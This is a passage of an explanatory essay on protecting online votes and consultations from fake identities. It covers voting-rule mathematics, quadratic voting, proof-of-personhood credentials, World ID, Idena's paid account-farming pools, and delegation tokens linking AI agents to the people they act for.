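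With *c* = 0.15, an option that leads by one vote has a 65% chance of winning, one that leads by three has a 95% chance, and one that leads by four is certain to win. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most 0.15, so it is worth at most 0.15 to the person who casts it. Since it also costs 0.15, nobody gains by cheating. The outcome depends on chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2*c*). Leads that small become rare as the electorate grows, and Wagman and Conitzer proved that the probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 100%.

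*c* is difficult to set because it depends on how much the outcome matters to someone. If a false identity costs £1 and the outcome is worth £100 to an ordinary resident, *c* is 0.01 and a lead of 50 votes guarantees victory. But the same outcome might be worth £1 million to a property developer. Under a rule designed for ordinary residents, the developer could pay £1 for an extra vote and raise the chance of success by one percentage point, a gain worth £10,000. To deter the developer, *c* would have to be one millionth. Victory would then be certain only with a lead of 500,000 votes, which is a 75% to 25% split among a million voters.

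Groups can also defeat the rule by sharing the cost. With *c* at 0.15 and two voters on each side, two allies who each buy one extra vote raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer designed a second rule that prevents this, but it follows the majority much less closely. With *c* at 0.1, an option with twice as many supporters as its rival wins only about 57% of the time in a large electorate.

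One example of a small cost is the puzzle that email services set to keep out automated programs. *When Agents Talk* reports that Moltbook introduced a verification puzzle for agents in early February 2026. But a puzzle that agents are supposed to pass is probably a small expense for someone who runs thousands of them.

### Quadratic voting

The economist Glen Weyl and others have promoted quadratic voting as a way for people to show how strongly they feel. Everyone receives the same number of credits to spend across several questions. Casting *v* votes on one question costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, people save their credits for the questions they care about most.

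Extra identities let a person get around the limits of quadratic voting. Someone who casts 100 votes under her own name spends 100² = 10,000 credits. If she spreads them evenly over 88 identities, each casts about 1.14 votes and uses about 1.29 credits, for a total of about 114. If the system allows only whole votes, 76 identities can cast one vote each and 12 can cast two, for a total of 124 credits.

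Splitting votes evenly over *k* identities divides their cost by *k*. The system charges more per vote when votes are concentrated in one account, and someone with many accounts can spread them out.

The advantage is even greater if the organisers give credits to every new account. With 100 credits per account, an honest participant can cast ten votes on the question she cares about most, while someone with 88 accounts can cast 880. Quadratic voting therefore depends even more than ordinary voting on a reliable list of participants, because it is meant to measure how strongly people feel as well as how many hold each view.

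### Requiring a larger majority for change

Communities that can't remove every fake voter may still be able to limit the damage. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) proposes a voting rule that favours the status quo. Because the rule doesn't treat all options alike, Conitzer's theorem doesn't apply to it. The rule is meant to be safe, meaning that fake voters can't change the status quo against the wishes of the real majority. It is also meant to be live, meaning that real voters can change the status quo even if every fake voter opposes them.

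Let *s* be the share of votes that are fake, and assume for now that every real voter takes part. Safety has to hold in the worst case, when all the fakes vote for change. They supply *s* of the votes, and real voters make up the remaining 1 − *s*. A majority of real voters is anything above (1 − *s*)/2. The proposal must therefore win more than

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2

of all votes. No lower threshold is safe, because the fakes and slightly less than half of the real voters could reach it together.

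The worst case for liveness is that all the fake voters vote against change. Even if every real voter supports the proposal, it gets only 1 − *s* of the votes. It passes if 1 − *s* is greater than (1 + *s*)/2, which requires *s* to be less than one third.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 votes are fake, so *s* is 20% and a proposal needs more than 600 votes. If all 200 fakes support it, it also needs at least 401 of the 800 real voters, a majority. If all 200 oppose it, real voters can still pass it, but only if at least 601 of them, or just over 75%, support it.

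| Share of votes that are fake | Votes needed for change | Real support needed if all fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 50% | over 50% |
| 10% | over 55% | over 61% |
| 20% | over 60% | over 75% |
| 30% | over 65% | over 93% |
| 33⅓% | over 66⅔% | impossible |

The rule is equivalent to adding imaginary votes for the status quo, one for each fake. The same idea works when people vote on a number. Suppose 1,000 voters, 200 of them fake, set an annual parking charge by median vote, and the present charge is £10. Among the 800 real voters, 350 want £10, 100 want £12 and 350 want £15, so their median is £12. If the fakes vote for £100, the median of all the votes rises to £15. Adding 200 imaginary votes for £10 brings it back to £12. If the fakes vote for £0 instead, the charge stays at £10. The fakes can stop the charge from changing, but they can't push it beyond what real voters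 want in either case.

Organisers need to know roughly how many votes are fake before they can set the threshold. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at Facebook profiles, and adding a margin of safety. That advice dates from 2019, and agents can now write convincing profiles. If organisers believe that 10% of votes are fake when the true figure is 20%, they will set the threshold at 55%. In a vote of 1,000, the 200 fakes then need only 351 of the 800 real voters, or 44%, to impose a change that most real voters oppose.

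### Low turnout makes the limit easier to reach

Some real voters don't vote, while an operator can make every fake account vote. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to cover this in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*. Let *s* now be the fake share of everyone on the list, and let *m* be the share who are real but don't vote. They proved that a voting rule of any kind can be both safe and live only if 3*s* + 2*m* is less than 1. They offer two combinations as workable, 20% fake with 20% abstaining and 10% fake with 35% abstaining, but in both cases 3*s* + 2*m* equals exactly 1, so both just fail the condition.

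This condition is strict because it allows for the possibility that everyone who abstained opposed the change. Even with no fakes, it fails once half the electorate abstains, so many ordinary elections would not meet it. If the people who vote are a random sample of the real electorate, the condition relaxes to 3*s* + *m* < 1, which means fakes must cast less than a third of the votes.

Turnout in online votes can be very low. Meir and colleagues mention a vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on spending part of the city's budget, in which only 4,800 of about 64,000 eligible people (7.5%) voted. Even under the relaxed condition, 2,400 fake accounts would have been enough to block any change, and 28 people could supply them at Moltbook's average number of accounts per person.

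### What protecting the status quo gives up

Moltbook had far too many accounts per person for any of these rules to help the account owners change anything. If each of the 17,000 owners had one legitimate vote and the rest of the 1.5 million accounts were fake, *s* would be about 98.9%. A safe rule would require more than 99.4% of the votes for any change, and the owners together would have 1.1%. Real voters can pass a change that all the fake accounts oppose only when there are fewer than 1.5 accounts per person.

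Above that limit, a cautious voting rule can still stop fake voters from imposing a change. A majority of real voters can block a proposal, but real voters may be unable to pass one even if they all vote for it.

This bargain is reasonable when the status quo is tolerable and a bad change would be hard to reverse, as with a constitution, but poor when people need to respond to something new. It also favours whoever benefits from current arrangements. A company that likes the existing rules on furnaces could block reform without winning a vote, either by adding enough fake voters or by persuading the organisers that there were so many fakes that they had to raise the threshold.

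Changing the default doesn't remove the problem. If a law expires unless voters renew it, the rule protects expiry, and fake voters can end a law that every real voter wants to keep. Organisers can choose which mistake to risk, but they can't rule out both once fake voters cast a third of the votes.

### Votes in proportion to wealth

Some organisations avoid Sybil attacks by counting property instead of people. Companies allocate votes by share, and many blockchain projects allocate them by digital token. A shareholder with 1,000 shares has 1,000 votes whether she keeps them in one account or in ten accounts of 100.

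The table compares three ways of counting for someone who has 10,000 credits, or 10,000 shares, and divides them evenly between accounts.

| Counting rule | Votes with one account | Votes with 88 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 1 | 88 |
| Quadratic voting | 100 | 938 |
| One vote per share | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Only the last rule gives her no reason to split her holding. But it is also unequal, because if splitting a holding never changes its total votes, someone with twice as many shares must have twice as many votes.

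Douceur's puzzles have much the same effect. A machine with 1,000 times the computing power can pass as 1,000 participants, so a vote among everyone who solved the puzzle is weighted by computing power.

Voting by wealth can be fair when people are deciding what to do with money they have invested, since those who invested more stand to lose more. It is much harder to defend for decisions about schools or policing, which affect people whether or not they own anything. In the town that had to choose between a swimming pool and a marina, allocating votes by wealth would let the ten richest households outvote the other 90 in the council as well as in the market.

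Replacing equal votes with voting by wealth would remove one of the protections people have if automation reduces their wages, because their votes would lose weight as their savings shrank. Communities that want to keep equal votes need proof of personhood, a way to show that each account belongs to one human being who holds no other. Voting by wealth doesn't need this proof because it counts money rather than people, but that also means it can't distinguish a person's money from that of a company run by AI agents.

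## Proving that an account belongs to one human being

A council that wants to give each resident one vote in an online poll faces four questions about every account. The first is whether a human is behind it. The second is whether the council has already counted that human, because a man with three phones can pass the same video check three times. The third is which human he is. A passport would show this, but the council can count him without knowing his name. The fourth is whether he is acting freely, and none of these checks shows whether someone is paying him to hand over his phone afterward.

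Proof of personhood is meant to show that an account holder is human and is counted only once. It deliberately leaves out the person's name, and it leaves out whether the person is acting freely because that is much harder to check. Many familiar tests don't suit this purpose. Distorted-letter puzzles are meant to screen out software, but they can't detect the same person returning, and AI can now solve them. A selfie with a driving licence reveals far more than the council needs.

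### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a system must do to prove that people are real without revealing who they are. A nurse might use such a system to join a forum where hospital staff discuss safety anonymously and each person is allowed one account.

A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a tax office, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it hasn't given her a credential before. Part of this check has to depend on something that happened offline, so that an AI agent can't enrol. She might turn up in person, or show a passport that she had to appear in person to get. In a typical design, her phone then creates a long secret number, and the issuer digitally signs it without seeing it. The issuer records that she has received her credential and stores as little else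 as possible.

When she joins the forum, her phone has to show that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In one illustration, a ring-shaped corridor has a single entrance and is blocked on the far side by a door that opens with a code. A woman who claims to know the code walks in and turns left or right while the checker looks away. He calls out which side she must come back from. If she knows the code, she can always obey, going through the door if necessary. If she doesn't, she succeeds only when he happens to call the side she chose. The checker never learns the code, and a bluffer has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds.

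A credential lets a phone prove mathematically to a forum that it holds a secret number signed by the issuer, without revealing the number or the signature. The phone does this by answering random challenges that it could answer reliably only if it held both.

With that proof alone, the nurse could prove the same thing again tomorrow and open a second account. So her phone also calculates a pseudonym for each service from her secret number. In one common method, every service has a public number. The phone raises it to the power of the secret, divides by a fixed prime and uses the remainder as the pseudonym. Suppose the secret is 7 and the prime is 23. For a forum whose number is 3, the phone calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2. For a dating site whose number is 4, it calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 8.

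The nurse is 2 every time she visits the forum, so it can refuse her a second account or ban her. But the forum and the dating site shouldn't be able to tell that their 2 and their 8 are the same woman. Anyone could find a secret this small by trying every possibility, so real systems use enormous numbers. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can link her pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. Websites could still recognise her in other ways, such as by her browser settings.

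Credentials also need to expire, or require regular checks that the original holder still has them, because people lose, sell and steal them. If the nurse loses her phone, the issuer can cancel her old credential only if it kept a record of which one was hers. Short expiry dates reduce the need for that record, since the lost credential soon stops working. But if a renewed credential contains a new secret, its holder gets a new pseudonym everywhere, so a banned user could return and a voter could vote again. A poll could prevent double voting by accepting only credentials issued before it opened, although anyone who lost a phone during the poll before voting would then miss it.

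Adler and colleagues thought AI systems could not pass as people offline or break the best cryptography, and the design relies on both limits. AI has become much better at mathematics since 2024, so issuers would be wise to plan for replacing their cryptography.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formalizes these ideas. It combines personhood credentials, which authorities issue, with "verifiable relationship credentials", which people issue to one another to record reputation and real-world dealings. The nurse might use both to show that she is a unique person whom other hospital staff have worked with, without naming herself or them.

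Choudhuri and colleagues specify security by describing an "ideal functionality", an imaginary official who does the job perfectly and never leaks anything. A cryptographer then proves that attackers can get nothing from the real system that they couldn't have got from the official. The researchers define Sybil resistance, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts this way, among other properties, and give efficient constructions that achieve them. These proofs don't ensure that the issuer is honest. If a corrupt clerk enrols ten invented people, the system will protect their privacy as it does for real people.

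### Checking that nobody enrols twice

An issuer therefore depends on its method of checking that a newcomer has not already enrolled. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) compares several methods, four of which are in the table.

| Method | Who may miss out | Who could create false people | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | Refugees, stateless people, undocumented migrants, people who have lost their papers | An official, or someone who fools or bribes one | Names, birth dates, document numbers |
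| Iris, face or fingerprint scans | People with injured eyes or worn fingerprints | Whoever controls a scanner | Body measurements that people can't change |
| Vouching by acquaintances | People with few contacts | Anyone who keeps separate groups of friends | Who knows whom |
| Simultaneous gatherings | People who are working, ill, caring for someone or in prison | Organisers who inflate the attendance | A list of random numbers |

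Government records are the obvious place to start because most adults in rich countries already appear in them. But each document is issued on the evidence of an earlier one. A fraudster who persuades one clerk to accept a forged birth certificate can build a second identity on it, and nothing in either identity's papers shows that the other exists. A state could also register fictitious citizens, which matters if the vote is about the state.

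Biometric scans check bodies rather than identity documents, but small error rates become a problem when each newcomer must be compared with everyone already enrolled. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two different irises once in 100,000 comparisons. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, so mistakes are rare. Enrolling one person in a system of a billion people takes a billion comparisons and would produce about 10,000 false matches. Requiring both irises to match would reduce the expected number to 0.1, if the second iris had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first's.

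India's Aadhaar system, which covers over a billion people, uses two irises and ten fingerprints, and flags a duplicate only when enough of them match. Ford points out that a fraudster who controls a scanner could exploit this by enrolling a false person with one real fingerprint and a set of artificial scans, then using the real finger for everyday checks.

More basically, vouching fails because friends can't testify that a woman has no second account. They can testify that she plays the piano, because they have heard her, but she would simply not mention a second account to them. Ford adds that people often have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate, so a system that asks friends to rule out second accounts invades people's privacy even when it works.

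Some systems add a penalty for lying. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman) describes one called Proof of Humanity. A newcomer submits a video, pays a deposit and needs one existing member to vouch for her. For several days, any member can challenge the entry and win the deposit if an online court agrees. The chance of winning the deposit gives members a reason to look for fakes, but newcomers need money to apply, and AI can now produce a convincing video.

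Ford prefers gatherings he calls pseudonym parties, which rely on a body being in only one place at a time. People enter a closed area before a deadline. The doors shut, and organisers scan one code from each person on the way out. They publish the list of codes, which anyone can compare with the size of the crowd. Nobody gives a name, and people can wear masks. The codes work as voting tokens until the next gathering.

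If several towns take part, they must all shut their doors at the same moment, which may be noon in one town and three in the morning in another. Ford suggests varying the time, or dividing the world into three regions and accepting that a few people near the borders will collect two tokens. To deter organisers from faking a whole event with AI-generated video, he proposes a secret lottery that sends volunteers from other towns to watch.

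Ford concludes that only in-person gatherings could be inclusive, equal, secure and private. He helped invent this method, and he admits that his comparison is informal and judges other systems by standards they may not have adopted. His criticisms of the alternatives are persuasive, but it is much less clear that millions of people would attend a gathering every few months to have a code scanned.

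### World ID and the European wallets

World ID is the best-known attempt to use scanning to check that each person registers only once. It comes from a project co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises. The project originally attracted people by giving them its own cryptocurrency.

World had more than three million participants around the start of 2024, according to Ohlhaver and colleagues, but that figure is probably well out of date. The app's reach is a poor guide to the current number because, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), people still have to visit an Orb before they can prove they are human.

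World's newest customers are employers. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that a World ID badge became generally available to business users of the video service Zoom in October 2026. The software compares the Orb's picture of a person with a live selfie and with frames from the call. This helps show that the person who enrolled is the one on the call, which is useful against deepfakes. But a company checking this has little reason to care whether an employee holds a second account. World also offers to put Orbs in offices. An employee whose manager recommends a scan may not feel free to refuse.

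Regulators have objected to both the scans and the payments. Torpey lists a May 2024 order in Hong Kong to stop scanning, on the grounds that collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data collected there, because the project had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order that October for a similar reason. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project.

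The company's defence is that it can't read the identities of the people it scans. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that the system encrypts them to prevent this, which would reduce the damage from a breach. But the system still has to check whether a new iris matches an old one, and anyone who could run that check freely could find out whether a particular person had enrolled.

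The European Union is building on government records instead. Its digital identity wallet is a phone app that will hold documents such as identity cards and driving licences. Each member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. Only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In December a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements. Perhaps Ozols did not count the three early wallets because nobody could yet certify them under final rules.

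A wallet mainly shows which human someone is. It could also hold a personhood credential, but only if the design stopped services and governments from linking its uses. Digital rights groups doubt that the safeguards are ready and warn that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Ozols says that using one will be optional, but that protects people only as long as services keep accepting alternatives.

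### A person with three issuers gets three votes

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, because a single global issuer could dictate terms to everyone and would hold a dangerous amount of data. Under this system, someone who enrols with a tax office, a bank and an iris-scanning company has three credentials and, in a poll that accepts all of them, three votes.

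Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on a bus lane.

| Credentials per person | People in favour | People against | Votes in favour | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 150 | 450 | 150 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 650 | 850 |

The bus lane loses with 43% of the votes, even though 55% of the people support it. In general, if everyone on one side has *k* credentials and everyone on the other has one, the first side wins once it makes up more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the population. With three issuers, *k* can be 3, so anything over a quarter of the population is enough. People with a bank account, a passport and a free afternoon to visit a scanner would tend to collect more credentials than those without.

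Counting each credential as a third of a vote doesn't help, because someone with only one credential would then have a third of a vote. Accepting a single issuer's credentials restores equality among the people who have them but shuts out everyone else.

The issuers could compare lists and allow each person to use only one credential. Cryptographic methods can find people who appear on two lists without revealing the rest, but only if both lists contain some of the same identifying information. A bank and a tax office might both hold a person's tax number, but a scanning company that never asked for names has nothing to match with their records. Giving all of them a shared identifier would recreate much of the central register that Adler and colleagues want to avoid.

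How much this matters depends on the use. A social network can tolerate three accounts per person, which is far better than Moltbook's average of 88. In a binding vote, it would be seriously unequal for some people to have three votes and others one, so organisers would probably do better to choose one list and work hard to include everybody on it.

### The Idena experiment

Even a perfect list wouldn't show whether the people on it control their own accounts. The best evidence on this comes from Idena, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) that launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one vote and an equal reward. Three people documented its first years, and their largely unflattering findings are more credible because two of them hold its tokens and one of them founded it.

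Idena tested participants with puzzles instead of asking for names or scans. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six puzzles within the same two minutes, so one person could rarely pass as two participants and hardly ever as three. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two orders, only one of which made a sensible story. People made the puzzles for one another. During the period studied, bots could not solve them well enough to create fake accounts, though a current AI system probably could. An account had to pass two tests to gain a vote and four to reach full "human" status.

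The designers also tried to stop people from selling accounts. The system locked away 20% of everything an account earned. Anyone with the account's private key, the secret code that controls it, could withdraw that money, but doing so destroyed the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked the seller keeping a copy of the key and taking the money. The buyer also had to keep passing the tests.

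The number of Idena accounts passed 6,000 within 18 months, mostly through word of mouth among blockchain enthusiasts. The ledger then showed groups of accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. From there the money went to currency exchanges and did not come back. There were also altered versions of Idena's software that hid the private keys from the people taking the tests. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted finding more than 500 people who would take the tests, or find others to take them, for payment in local currency.

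Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers. Buying an account outright was risky, so puppeteers in effect hired people by the session and kept the keys themselves. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 for up to half an hour's work every few weeks. The median hourly wage was about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay the going rate and keep most of the reward.

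Idena's developers first tried warning people with watermarks on the puzzles, but this had little effect. In March 2021 they decided to officially recognize the groups. Accounts could now join a pool, which ran one computer for all its members and had one vote in total. Operators no longer needed members' private keys to run a pool.

The change made pools visible and more profitable. Let *a* be the number of accounts in a pool, *r* the reward for each, *t* the cost of getting a person to take the test and *n* the cost of running a computer. Before the change, the operator made *a*(*r* − *t* − *n*). Afterwards, the operator made *a*(*r* − *t*) − *n*. If *r* is $10, *t* is $3 and *n* is $1, the profit from a pool of 500 accounts would rise from $3,000 to $3,499 per session, while a person on her own would still pay the full dollar to run her computer.

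Pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022, while independent accounts fell from 62% to 27%. All 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 members showed signs that someone else held the members' keys. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities. These made up less than 0.6% of the entities in the network, but they controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and the distribution of about 24% of rewards.

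The network had roughly 15,000 accounts at the time, so the 23 entities averaged about 260 accounts each. Puppeteering may have been more widespread, because the analysis left out 84 medium-sized pools that held another 21.5% of accounts.

Some participants may have willingly given up their keys for convenience. Ohlhaver and colleagues accept that the ledger alone can't rule this out, but they argue that an honest service of this size would have advertised and drawn some complaints, and they found neither. Operators who controlled about 14% of accounts also said they paid people to take the tests, and an Egyptian operator's video showed children taking them. The evidence that a few operators controlled the accounts is strong, but any estimate of how many participants understood what they had given away relies more on inference.

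### Why checking for humans did not stop vote buying

Idena's test worked as intended, in that nearly every account had a real person behind it who took the test alone. But the test only established who was present for two minutes, and whoever held the private key controlled the account for the rest of the month. With any credential, the person who passes the check may not be the one who later uses the account. Adler and colleagues expect that if a service doesn't limit how often people can use a credential, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and then pass them to AI-powered users.

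Verification does make influence more expensive. The bloc of 2,000 that nearly always wins among a million voters choosing at random would have to be real people who would not otherwise have voted. If each accepted what an Idena account earned in a session, the bloc would cost between $4,000 and $28,000. The 40,000 or so people needed to overturn a 52% majority would cost up to about $560,000. Recruiting that many people secretly would be hard, but a large company with a lot at stake could afford to pay them.

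Idena's puppeteers had little voting power because each pool had only one vote. The larger pools had 61% of the accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes, while independent accounts had about 89% of the votes. In May 2022, the independents voted to make rewards depend partly on how much money an account had locked away.

That outcome is less reassuring than it looks, because the operators had registered as pools to save money and could have left and regained their members' votes after three more sessions. Nobody saw them try, presumably because they cared about the rewards. A puppeteer who wanted to win a vote would have kept the accounts out of a pool so that they looked like several hundred independent people. Idena also gave up one person, one vote to protect its decisions.

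World ID has had similar trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports of people in China buying credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, at an alleged price of $30. They expect better protection against outright sales would push buyers towards renting, as it did on Idena.

### Secret ballots, second votes and private booths

Democracies have dealt with vote buying mainly through the secret ballot. Buyers can't check how someone voted, so a seller can take the money and vote as they like, which gives buyers little reason to pay. This only works if voters cast their own ballots. If a seller hands over their phone or private key, the buyer can cast the vote directly, even if the ballot is encrypted.

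A live face check at the moment of voting would at least require the real holder to be there. World's app already has such a selfie check. But the company concedes in its technical paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, that nobody can fully trust what a user's phone or camera reports. A puppeteer can also pay people to look at the camera, as Idena's operators paid people to solve puzzles.

Another defence is to let people change their votes. In Estonia's online elections, voters can vote again and only the last vote counts, so a woman whose husband watched her vote can change it later. This helps much less if a buyer holds the voter's key until the polls close, unless the voter can also have the issuer cancel the credential and replace it. Buyers would then pay less, because any seller might do this. On Idena, however, few participants ever took their accounts back, and some may not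 have known they had accounts.

Ford proposes to counter vote buying and coercion by giving people fake voting tokens along with their real one. At his gatherings, each person would enter a private booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fakes. She knows the first one printed is real, but she can't prove it to anyone, so she can sell the fakes and still vote as she wishes. If only one seller in ten hands over a real token, a buyer who pays $14 per token spends $140 for each vote that counts. Organisers would have to collect phones at the door to stop people from filming the tokens as they print. Someone whose abuser is waiting outside could use the real token in the booth to delegate her vote to a person or party she trusts, and leave with only fakes.

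This is the most complete defense against vote buying, though Ford described the machine as unfinished. It protects people who have a preference and want to keep their vote. But someone who doesn't care about the result loses nothing by selling the real token, and someone who doesn't understand the tokens may hand over the whole sheet. Many of Idena's puppets were probably in that position.

Ohlhaver and colleagues would instead look for accounts that behave alike and give them less weight. That might catch 500 accounts controlled by one person, but it could also penalise 500 members of a trade union who sincerely agree with one another. If the organisers keep votes equal, they have to protect each voter's choice in person, and some people will not be able to come. Voting in person still seems worthwhile for an election every few years, but probably not for a weekly poll about parking.

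## Tying an AI agent to the person it acts for

Many people would rather have an agent answer their council's weekly poll about parking than answer it themselves. The council then needs to know which resident each agent is answering for, and whether that resident's other agents have already replied. This requires principal binding, a checkable link from an agent to the person or organisation answerable for it. Proof of personhood doesn't show which agents act for whom.

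### Why there is no natural way to count agents

Proof of uniqueness works for people because each person has one body, which lasts a lifetime and can't be copied. Agents have no such body, so giving each one its own proof is harder than it may seem. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) assume that anyone can copy an agent at negligible cost, and point out that we have no dependable way to pick out one agent among thousands with the same structure.

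*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. Asking the model to regenerate a reply creates a new instance. If the user continues both versions of the conversation, each branch gets its own ID, linked to the original conversation. The paper tentatively suggests that a saved chat should keep its ID when the user reopens it. Combining several instances into a larger system creates another instance.

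If a woman asks an agent whether to support a bus lane, regenerates the reply twice and continues all three conversations, she has three instances under these rules. That could help an investigator trace a fraudulent payment to one conversation, but it gives the council no reason to count her three times. An equally sensible rule could treat the whole exchange as one agent, and under either rule she could easily add more. A council that wants to give people equal influence therefore has to count principals.

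Ramil and colleagues propose a framework that supports this conclusion. It checks an agent's code, its behaviour over time, its cryptographic key and a signed delegation from a human. Copies of an agent share code and behave in much the same way, and each can have its own key, so only the delegation helps establish how many people are involved.

### Identity, responsibility, permission and control

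Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the link between an agent and a person to a car's licence plate. A plate helps the police find the car's keeper, but it doesn't show whether the keeper let someone else drive it or whether the brakes work. Similarly, it takes different kinds of evidence to show who is linked to an agent, whether that person authorised its use, and whether it works properly.

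| Question | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | An agent ID | Who runs it |
| Who answers for it? | A link to a person or organisation | Whether they asked for this action |
| What may it do? | A signed delegation | Whether it will stay within its limits |
| Can anyone stop it? | Approval steps, spending caps, a way to shut it down | Whether they will notice a problem in time |

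Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, warns that a website can't decide whether to admit an agent from its identity alone. Knowing who owns an agent also doesn't guarantee that the owner can control it.

The law already has rules about who answers for a human agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for anything a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission to do. This saves a shop from investigating every buyer's assistant. It is uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents, but companies can't count on escaping responsibility for them. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

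A signed delegation would let the shop check an agent's authority directly. But if the shop didn't check the agent's spending limit, it might find it harder to claim in a dispute that the purchase looked authorised.

### How a delegation works

South and colleagues propose building delegation on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A woman who wants a dishwasher fitted by Friday for under £700, for example, could delegate that task to an agent.

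1. She logs in to an identity provider, such as a technology company, which issues a signed token describing her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It contains a digital fingerprint of each of the other tokens, so nobody can use it for a different person or agent. It allows the agent to buy one dishwasher and have it fitted, to spend up to £700, and to act until Friday evening. It also gives an address where anyone can check whether she has cancelled it.
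4. The agent buys a machine for £540, then hires a specialist booking agent to find a plumber. It passes on part of her authority in a new token, which covers only plumbing, up to £120, until Thursday.
5. The plumber's software checks every signature back to the woman, confirms that each token is still in force, and checks that the job falls within the limits.

The booking agent is acting for her here, whereas the repairs firm's agent in the original example acted for the firm.

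Each token can only narrow the permissions granted by the one before it. If the tokens in a chain allow sets of actions S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, spending limits L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ and expiry times T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, the last agent may do only what appears in every set, spend at most the smallest limit, and act only until the earliest expiry. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a research survey, notes that an AI model may choose which powers to pass on, but cryptography can stop it from passing on more than it has. The model could still pass on more than the task needs, for example by letting the booking agent spend £120 when plumbers charge £60.

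These checks alone don't enforce her total budget. Suppose her agent gives three booking agents a £120 token each, hoping one of them finds a plumber. If all three succeed, they spend £360 and her total reaches £900, although every token in the chain was valid and nobody exceeded an individual limit. No plumber could detect this, because each sees only one job.

Someone therefore has to keep a running total of spending for the woman at the root of the chain. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves the money before each purchase, against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit, and then issues a single-use credential. The first booking would reserve £120 of her remaining £160, and the other two would fail.

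Cancelling a token is more complicated when agents share helpers. The booking agent may also work for 1,000 other customers. If the woman cancels her delegation, it should lose her authority but keep theirs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that cancels individual links. People can still use a shared agent as long as at least one independent chain of permission leads to it.

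Tokens work best for limits that ordinary software can check, such as a price, a date or a list of shops. South and colleagues suggest that people describe what they want in plain language and a model turn this into formal rules for them to approve. If a dishonest seller then tricks the agent, the rules still apply. But ordinary software can't check an instruction to hire "a reliable plumber", and people who have to approve too many requests start approving them without reading them.

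### How 88 agents become one response

Suppose a council accepts one response per person to a consultation, and a man has 88 agents, the average per account owner on Moltbook. His personhood credential gives him a single pseudonym for this consultation, and each of his agents carries a delegation linked to that pseudonym. When a second agent responds, the council's software detects that it already has a response under the same pseudonym. It can keep the latest response or ask him to choose one, and it counts him once in either case.

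The result depends on what the delegation leads back to.

| What the council counts | One man with 88 agents | 88 people who use one shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 88 | 1 |
| Email accounts behind the agents | As many as he opens, up to 88 | 88 |
| Verified people behind the agents | 1 | 88 |

Counting agents would be unfair in both cases, because it would also leave 87 of the people who share an agent uncounted. Counting email accounts would be fairer to them, but the man could still open more accounts. South and colleagues let a person delegate to an agent using anything from an email account to a robust digital identity. That flexibility suits shopping, where the seller mainly wants to be paid. A consultation can use delegations to count people only if each person has a single identity to delegate from.

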